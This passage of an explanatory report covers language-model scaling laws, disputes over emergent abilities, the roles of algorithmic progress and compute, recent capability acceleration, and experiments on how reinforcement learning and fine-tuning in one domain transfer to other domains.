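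With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. The table shows how the predicted loss changes as the number of parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*) each grow. Training compute is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to the first row | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
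|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 2.333 | 9.7% |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 2.328 | 9.7% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.955 | 14.2% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. Neither parameters nor data can fully replace the other. With 20 billion tokens of training data, the loss could not fall below 2.17 no matter how large the model was.

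DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and used nearly five times the data and about the same compute. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, while Gopher scored 60%.

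### Smooth averages and sudden gains

A smooth fall in loss could hide thousands of sudden gains, because loss is an average over every kind of token. Michaud and colleagues (2023) showed how this can happen by training small networks on hundreds of unrelated puzzles at once, some of which came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally the common ones first, but the average error followed a smooth curve. It is uncertain whether language models learn in such separate pieces, but the experiment shows that a smooth average isn't evidence of smooth progress on each skill.

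Wei and colleagues (2022) collected what seemed to be real examples of sudden gains. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example was telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM, with about five times as much compute, beat chance. Before PaLM, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that scale would not help with this problem.

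Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole number right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. The skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the curves became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

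This is convincing for many of the curves. It is less help in predicting what the next model will do, because many uses are all-or-nothing, as with a phone number that is useless if one digit is wrong. Some jumps also remain under scores that give partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and found that results on MMLU and on primary-school word problems stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with a score that gave credit for partial confidence. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

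The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a curve bends sharply, but a forecaster using their explanation would need to know in advance which smooth quantity to measure and what level of it is enough.

### Separating scale from better methods

Researchers can isolate the effect of better methods by holding performance constant and measuring how much less compute is needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost about elevenfold over the same period.

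Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed language model results published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. But they attributed most of the overall improvement to using more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated where those savings came from. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period. By removing the main innovations one by one from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, or under a hundredfold after adding other improvements from the literature. Much of the gap closed once they measured how the benefits changed with scale. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind current language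 models, over its predecessor grew from modest in small networks to enormous in large ones. The relative contributions of methods and compute may therefore have no fixed values, since some methods are only worth using with a lot of compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware, gives an unusually clean measurement of progress at small scale. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have made the training 33 times faster since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. Most of the work went into ideas that failed. The result probably overstates progress in general, because everyone is optimising for one small model and some of the steps only make better use of the chip.

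When Anthropic disclosed its compute figures, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a large part of recent gains came from better algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. The low figures support him, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from what came after. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, suspects that the advances of early 2026 came largely from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He didn't measure this, and a developer can improve the tools and the model at the same time.

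### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's later comparison, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The acceleration was apparently driven by reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

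Larger pretraining runs can't explain much of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
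| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pretraining, gained 10 points. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The main difference between GPT-4o and the two reasoning models was large-scale reinforcement learning, which also takes compute. OpenAI said that it had used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, both in training and in reasoning. So compute may well have driven the acceleration of 2024, but developers were using it for reinforcement learning and longer answers instead of for training on more text.

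### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss, which he calls log-perplexity, is measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary text, and the two sets can't be compared directly.

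Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

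The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, an average of 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

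A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems and then applied its saved-up ideas using many more chips, the loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. This is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

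Anthropic's record is some evidence for the catch-up account. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's, and that METR thinks the difference is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the preceding years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A simple test will be whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling at this speed through 2027, after the backlog of ideas has run out.

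Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the earlier figures. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 could hardly have produced a bend in 2026. Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the value for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so other companies' models can reach similar values.

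Broad capability did not accelerate when OpenAI's loss started to fall faster. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss describes only the raw pretrained model. OpenAI agrees that its measure misses chain-of-thought reasoning, even though such reasoning brings drastic gains in capability.

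Pachocki nevertheless treats loss as the main source of new abilities. He associates a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning, and values below 0.8 with advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz objects that everything was improving over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the advance in mathematics. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 gives some support to that objection.

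METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this attribution. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he notes that progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold, in 2024, before Anthropic's did in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up could be the effect of reinforcement learning, which arrived later there. METR saw internal evidence that it could not publish, so outsiders can't settle this. More compute and data clearly contributed to the progress of 2026, but no public measurement shows what share of the acceleration they account for.

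### Data, checkable answers and unevenness

AI's strengths largely match the supply of data. One public collection of computer code, The Stack v2, holds about 900 billion tokens. Robotics has no comparable collection of data. The robotics company Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded physical manipulation, a large amount for the field. Reading the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for its Llama 3 language model would take a person about 750 million hours, almost 3,000 times as long, though an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement.

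Karpathy argues that current models are uneven because they improve most near tasks whose answers a computer can check. Part of this is well established. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format, and the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Practice with automatic checking can evidently produce very large gains on checkable problems.

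It is less clear that the gains elsewhere are smaller. DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, R1, shared a base with its ordinary chat model, V3. R1 scored 80% on AIME, compared with 39% for V3, but the improvement was only from 25% to 30% on short factual questions and from 88.5% to 90.8% on MMLU. This looks like what Karpathy describes, although there was little room left to improve on MMLU. But R1 also did much better on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges open-ended answers, scoring 88% against V3's 70%. DeepSeek had also trained R1 on writing examples and on predictions of what people prefer, so the comparison can't show how far practice in mathematics helped with anything else.

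Checkability may cause the unevenness more than data or effort does, but this is an inference. Breunig's *2025 in Review* gives a slightly different explanation for that year, crediting synthetic data for tasks such as mathematics and code. The two explanations are hard to separate because checkers also help produce data. A model can attempt a problem a thousand times, and developers keep the attempts that pass. Code also had an enormous market, and developers could tell from their own work whether a model was improving.

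Tasks that have only one of these two advantages are more informative.

| | A computer can check answers cheaply | Checking takes a person or a physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful human data | Ordinary code, competition mathematics | Translation, conversation |
| Scarce human data | Proofs in Lean | Household robotics, managing a long project |

By 2025 people had written only about two million lines of mathematics in Lean, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of problems, most of which a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing. A checker determined which of its proofs were valid. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Checking seems to have made up for much of the shortage of human-written Lean. By contrast, no program can reliably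 check a translation between human languages, but models were already good at translating before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard stage of training.

So either advantage seems to be enough for rapid progress, which is a weaker claim than Karpathy's. AI has lagged most on the tasks in the bottom right-hand corner, which have neither advantage. But examples picked by intuition, like these, are easy to choose with hindsight, and the table leaves out how long practice takes. A camera can often show whether a robot has folded a shirt, but the robot needs about a minute for each attempt, and a computer can run thousands of short programs in that time.

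The measurements also favour checkable work. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, because these are practical to score. If models had improved just as much at handling an awkward meeting, hardly any benchmark would have recorded it. A proper test of Karpathy's explanation would involve training one pretrained model in a checkable subject and an uncheckable one, with equal compute and effort for each, and having human experts grade both. Without such an experiment, both the size and the cause of the gap between checkable and uncheckable work are uncertain.

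## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Researchers testing for transfer need to control which tasks a model is trained on, so most have used small open models, which anyone can download and a university can afford to train further.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt to train one network on hundreds of unrelated tasks. It used the same 1.18 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm. The researchers converted pixels, words and joystick movements into tokens, and Gato predicted the next token as a language model does. If the token stood for an action, the game or robot carried it out. About 85% of the training examples came from games, simulations and robots, and most of these were recordings of specialist programs that already did the tasks well.

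Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist for each task scores 100%. It matched or beat the average human player in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. The Atari-only network probably had far more practice at those games, so the difference doesn't prove that training on other tasks hurt Gato's play, but that training clearly didn't make up for the lost practice.

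The researchers also tested whether Gato's broad training helped it learn new tasks. They removed four tasks from the training data and trained smaller versions of the network on different parts of the remaining data. They then trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the removed tasks.

| New task | After training on everything else | After training on text and pictures only |
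|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result, ahead of training on similar tasks alone | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Worse than no training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than training on similar tasks alone | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than the others, even though the full training data included dozens of other Atari games. The researchers suspect that Boxing looks too different from the earlier training data. They think training on pictures helped with the apple task because its 3D scenes look fairly natural. In these four cases, earlier training helped when it resembled the new task, and variety alone was not enough.

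### How an experiment on a language model works

Later experiments mostly start from a language model and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. They trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain, and tested every copy in all four domains. One domain was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

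The table gives the gains in percentage points, the difference between the score at the end of training and the score at the start.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The other three copies are compared with the one trained on the tested domain. Logic training raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while mathematics training raised it to only 30%, a gain 12% as large. But logic training improved the mathematics score by 94% as much as mathematics training did.

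Yang, Wang and colleagues summarise the gain in mathematics from training on other domains as approximately 25%. They mean percentage points, and the actual gains ranged from 18 to 24 points. The relative gains are much larger. For example, logic training raised the mathematics score from 36.4% to 60.6%, a rise of 24 points but a relative gain of 66%.

The gains in science are less impressive than they look. The test, GPQA, has graduate-level questions with four options, so guessing should score 25%. All four copies of the model began at around 10%, which suggests that they often gave answers the grading program couldn't read. The score rose to 20% after mathematics training and 22% after logic training, both still worse than guessing. Much of the transfer may have come from learning to answer in the right format.

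### Which domains gain from others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar asymmetry in larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They compiled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, and trained copies on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance in logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a piece of code will do without running it) improved little without direct training. Even in mathematics and code, most of the transfer was to easier tests, and scores on AIME, the American mathematics contest, rose much less.

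The researchers think pretraining explains the transfer into mathematics. The Qwen models' pretraining data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any task may bring out skills the models already have. If so, the transfer is weak evidence that narrow training builds general ability, because the ability came from the broad pretraining. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, so they are a better test, and performance on them improved little.

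The GURU researchers also trained a copy of the model on all six domains together, using the same 3,000 problems from each. It generally did as well in each domain as the copy trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better, so training on the other domains at least didn't hurt. When the researchers trained on the whole collection, their two models averaged 43.3% and 54.2% over 17 tests, beating the best comparable open models by 7.9 and 6.7 percentage points. The paper prints these differences as percentages, but the relative gains would be 22% and 14%.

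Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, which used the same six categories but smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, whereas in the GURU experiments simulation had gained little from anything except direct practice. Part of this disagreement may arise because, when presenting their results, Cheng, Hao and colleagues scaled the gains on each test separately, so a gain of several points could look negligible beside a much larger one from direct practice.

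In the study of smaller models, mathematics was among the least useful domains to train on for improving the others. It raised simulation scores by only 5.0 points, which is discouraging given how much developers rely on mathematics for reinforcement learning.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also estimated transfer while training was still going on. The gradient *g* for a domain is the direction in which changing the parameters θ would increase the model's error there fastest, so training takes a small step of size η the opposite way. A step for domain *a* changes the error *L* in domain *b* approximately as follows:

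L_b(θ − ηg_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_a · g_b)

The product g_a · g_b is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a training step then reduces the error in both domains. When the product is negative, learning one domain increases the error in the other. Choosing what to train the model on partly by this measure raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method based only on how quickly the model was learning each domain.

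Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, included legal, medical and financial questions as well as domains with clear-cut answers. They first compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models had gained 2.9 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and one coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it.

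These 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 40,000 problems from each domain. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, medicine or finance. Training on questions that depend on specialist knowledge did help with mathematics and code. *Breaking Barriers* is evidence that progress in mathematics and code does not spread by itself to professional work, although a model this small may lack the legal or medical knowledge that better reasoning would need.

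Increasing model size doesn't reliably improve transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training brought only marginal gains in code and science at several model sizes, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

### New skills or readable answers

A model that knows the answer but presents it in the wrong form scores zero. Training can fix this quickly, and the gain then looks like transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the "Instruct" version, which had already learned to follow instructions. Comparing the two can show how much this effect matters. Their mathematics data were either competition problems or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

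Mathematics training raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% with competition problems and to 21.1% with Countdown. It lowered the average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6% with competition problems and to 29.6% with Countdown.

| Model | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.1% | 64.8% | 17.9% | 0.3% |
| Base, after competition problems | 82.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
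| Base, after Countdown | 23.8% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Instruct | 82.9% | 62.8% | 10.1% | 31.5% |
| Instruct, after competition problems | 78.1% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| Instruct, after Countdown | 79.9% | 61.2% | 24.3% | 29.4% |

Most of the base model's improvement was on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. But the Instruct version scored 31.5% on these before any reinforcement learning, and mathematics training lowered its score slightly. Training the base model on code also raised its score from 0.3% to 31.2%. The base model had probably been failing to answer properly, and training on almost anything fixed that. Knights and knaves puzzles are better evidence of transfer, since the Instruct version gained about 15 points on them from either kind of mathematics training.

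The loss in coding also comes partly from the form of the model's answers. After training on competition problems, the base model gained 12 points on one coding test and lost 26 on the other, although both require short Python programs. A model that had forgotten how to program would have done worse on both. The Instruct version's average fell by a more believable two to seven points.

Li and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing can severely lower scores. Results on zebra puzzles show how large such effects might be. Li and colleagues' base model scored 21% on these puzzles after mathematics training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested two other models that had started from Qwen2.5-7B and been trained on mathematics, and neither scored above 1%. The puzzles and scoring rules weren't identical, but the gap is wide enough to make relying on any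 single score unwise.

Some of the test problems may also have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reasoning Gym* by writing more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic problems raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Memorised answers can't explain these gains.

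Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model hardly learned to play. In a related test, training on some games raised its score on an unfamiliar game from 0% to only 3.3%. The algebra gain therefore can't have come from skill at games. The model may instead have learned the answer format, which earned a small reward, or a habit of working through problems in order. Such a habit would be useful in many domains, but learning it falls well short of learning mathematics from games.

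Mathematics practice in Reasoning Gym also raised the Qwen model's score on the older MATH benchmark by 9.7 points. The same kind of practice raised the score of Meta's same-sized Llama model by 1.1 points. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which even random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models, while other model families responded much less. Most transfer experiments use Qwen. Because its mathematics scores rise so easily, an increase after practice in another domain is weak evidence that the practice taught it any mathematics.

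### Trial and error compared with imitation

Developers can also train a model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce worked solutions word for word. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared this method with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems and base model, Qwen3-14B. They used correct solutions from a larger Qwen model for supervised fine-tuning and only the final answers for reinforcement learning.

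| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both worked well in mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning badly damaged several unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly makes some of the model's existing ways of answering more common. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's solutions, which changes it more. Huan and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how far each method shifted the model's word probabilities.

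The paper's transfer index divides the relative gain in other domains by the relative gain in mathematics, and it can be very misleading. A third version of the model, which imitated shorter solutions, improved little in mathematics and got worse at programming, yet it scored 742 on the index for other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the difference comes from the planning test, where a rise from 10.7% to 69.3% is a relative gain of almost 550%. This far outweighs the results on the other tests, and dividing by the small gain in mathematics inflates the index further. The paper also gives the wrong average for the reinforcement-learning version's scores on the four other reasoning tests, which is 51.0%, not 60.0%.

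Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested similar Qwen3 models on five basic skills, such as calculating, recalling facts and spotting mistakes. Reinforcement learning left the skills fairly balanced, while supervised fine-tuning raised one or two and pushed others below their starting level. This result supports the comparison by Huan and colleagues but isn't fully independent of it, because the two papers share a training method and an author. Bai, Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both transferred weakly to tasks that need little reasoning.

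A newer experiment suggests that reinforcement learning in one domain can harm performance in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen3-14B base model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests Qwen got better and Gemma got worse. The difference may not be due to the model family, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen base model had not. Gemma therefore had less to gain from learning to answer properly and more to lose.

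A third method, on-policy distillation, combines features of both. The model writes its own attempt, and a stronger "teacher" model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), training on code or science questions with this method generally improved performance in mathematics, even without mathematics questions in the training set. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject. The mathematical ability came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that learning to code improves mathematics. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a model imitates a more capable one.

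### Forgetting and the order of training

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose an explanation for why the same training can help with one task and harm another. They treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that earned rewards more common, including on problems that only resemble the training problems.

Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% on a new kind of problem, and is then trained on mathematics, which rewards A and B equally but not C. In the limiting case, C disappears and A and B keep their relative proportions, so A rises to 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) and B to 37.5% (30 ÷ 80). The success rate on the new problem rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B solves it, and falls from 20% to zero if only C does. The model has not learned a new strategy in either case.

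In one experiment, researchers collected 16 answers from a model to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 13% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent, since 16 answers are too few to show everything a model can do.

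Giving a model more attempts at each problem gives a better idea of what it can do at all. In mathematics, training usually raised the success rate on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that was very hard for the Qwen model, mathematics training raised both the first-attempt score, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. This is some of the best evidence that training in one domain can extend what a model can do in another.

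The order of training also matters. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained some models in two domains, one after the other. In a separate final evaluation, a model that learned mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. One that learned science first scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, which is no better than guessing. Without the mathematics stage it would have scored about 38% in science, so learning mathematics raised the science score when it came first but lowered it when it came second.

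With three domains, the average score was 69% for the best reported sequence and 56% for the worst. Mixing all three from the start averaged 72%, although the best sequence scored higher in mathematics. Researchers who tested only one order could have concluded, depending on which one, that training on mathematics either helps performance in science or destroys it. The results come from a single small model, so the best order may be different for other models.

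### A puzzle solver that fails on easy puzzles

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space, and the player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026), the journalist Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model to play the puzzle and found a surprising gap in what the model could do.

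Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the space, and a full stop for "solved". Each sentence began with 16 symbols describing the starting board, then listed the tiles in the order they were moved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the network was trained only to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

The network solved 99.9% of random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the moves the conventional program would have played. It can't have memorised the solutions, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and it had seen a million. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made several unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability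 of over 97%.

The training data explain this. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of completion, so a network trained on a million of them had probably never started from one that close. Nearly finished boards, which a person learning the puzzle would find easiest, were out of distribution for this network.

Every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from completion, and the network almost always plays that last move correctly. But it had never seen such a board written out at the start of a sentence, and it failed to transfer the skill between these two presentations of the same position, which are much more alike than mathematics and law.

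Adding some nearly solved boards to the training data would probably fix the problem, but somebody would first have to notice that they were missing. Such an omission is easy to spot for a puzzle but hard to spot for a general-purpose model. But a large language model learns from far more varied data, and many different tasks may teach it the same skill. Bhatia's network shows that near-perfect performance can coexist with an absurd failure, but it can't show how common such failures are in larger models.

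### Ways of working and larger models

Some of the more encouraging results come from teaching models a way of working rather than a subject. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to write and run Python programs while solving mathematics problems, then tested them with the same tool on science and other general questions. The average score rose from 44.7% to 53.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.8% to 62.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Giving the models the tool without training had lowered their scores, so the training evidently taught them something about using it. However, many of the questions require calculation, which a program helps with in any subject.

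The largest model in these experiments is Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained it on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. None of the tasks was software engineering. Afterwards, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

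On the software tasks, the model also ran a formal test of its work in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Checking one's work and changing no more than necessary are useful in both office work and programming, so the model plausibly learned these habits in one domain and applied them in the other. A lack of similar habits spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch AI.

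This study warrants caution because Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to just two or three of its 89 tasks. The office tasks used in training included command-line work, so that benchmark is closer to the training than it seems. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a strong model from another Chinese company, and may have picked up some of Kimi's approach to programming. Mehta and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in showing that such data is widely useful.

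Results from small models may not hold for the leading ones. Larger models have more knowledge and partly learned skills to build on, but they have also been trained on so many domains that transfer may add little. The published evidence on size is mixed. The GURU researchers found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the tool-using models gained slightly more at the larger size. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the larger models did worse on logic puzzles.

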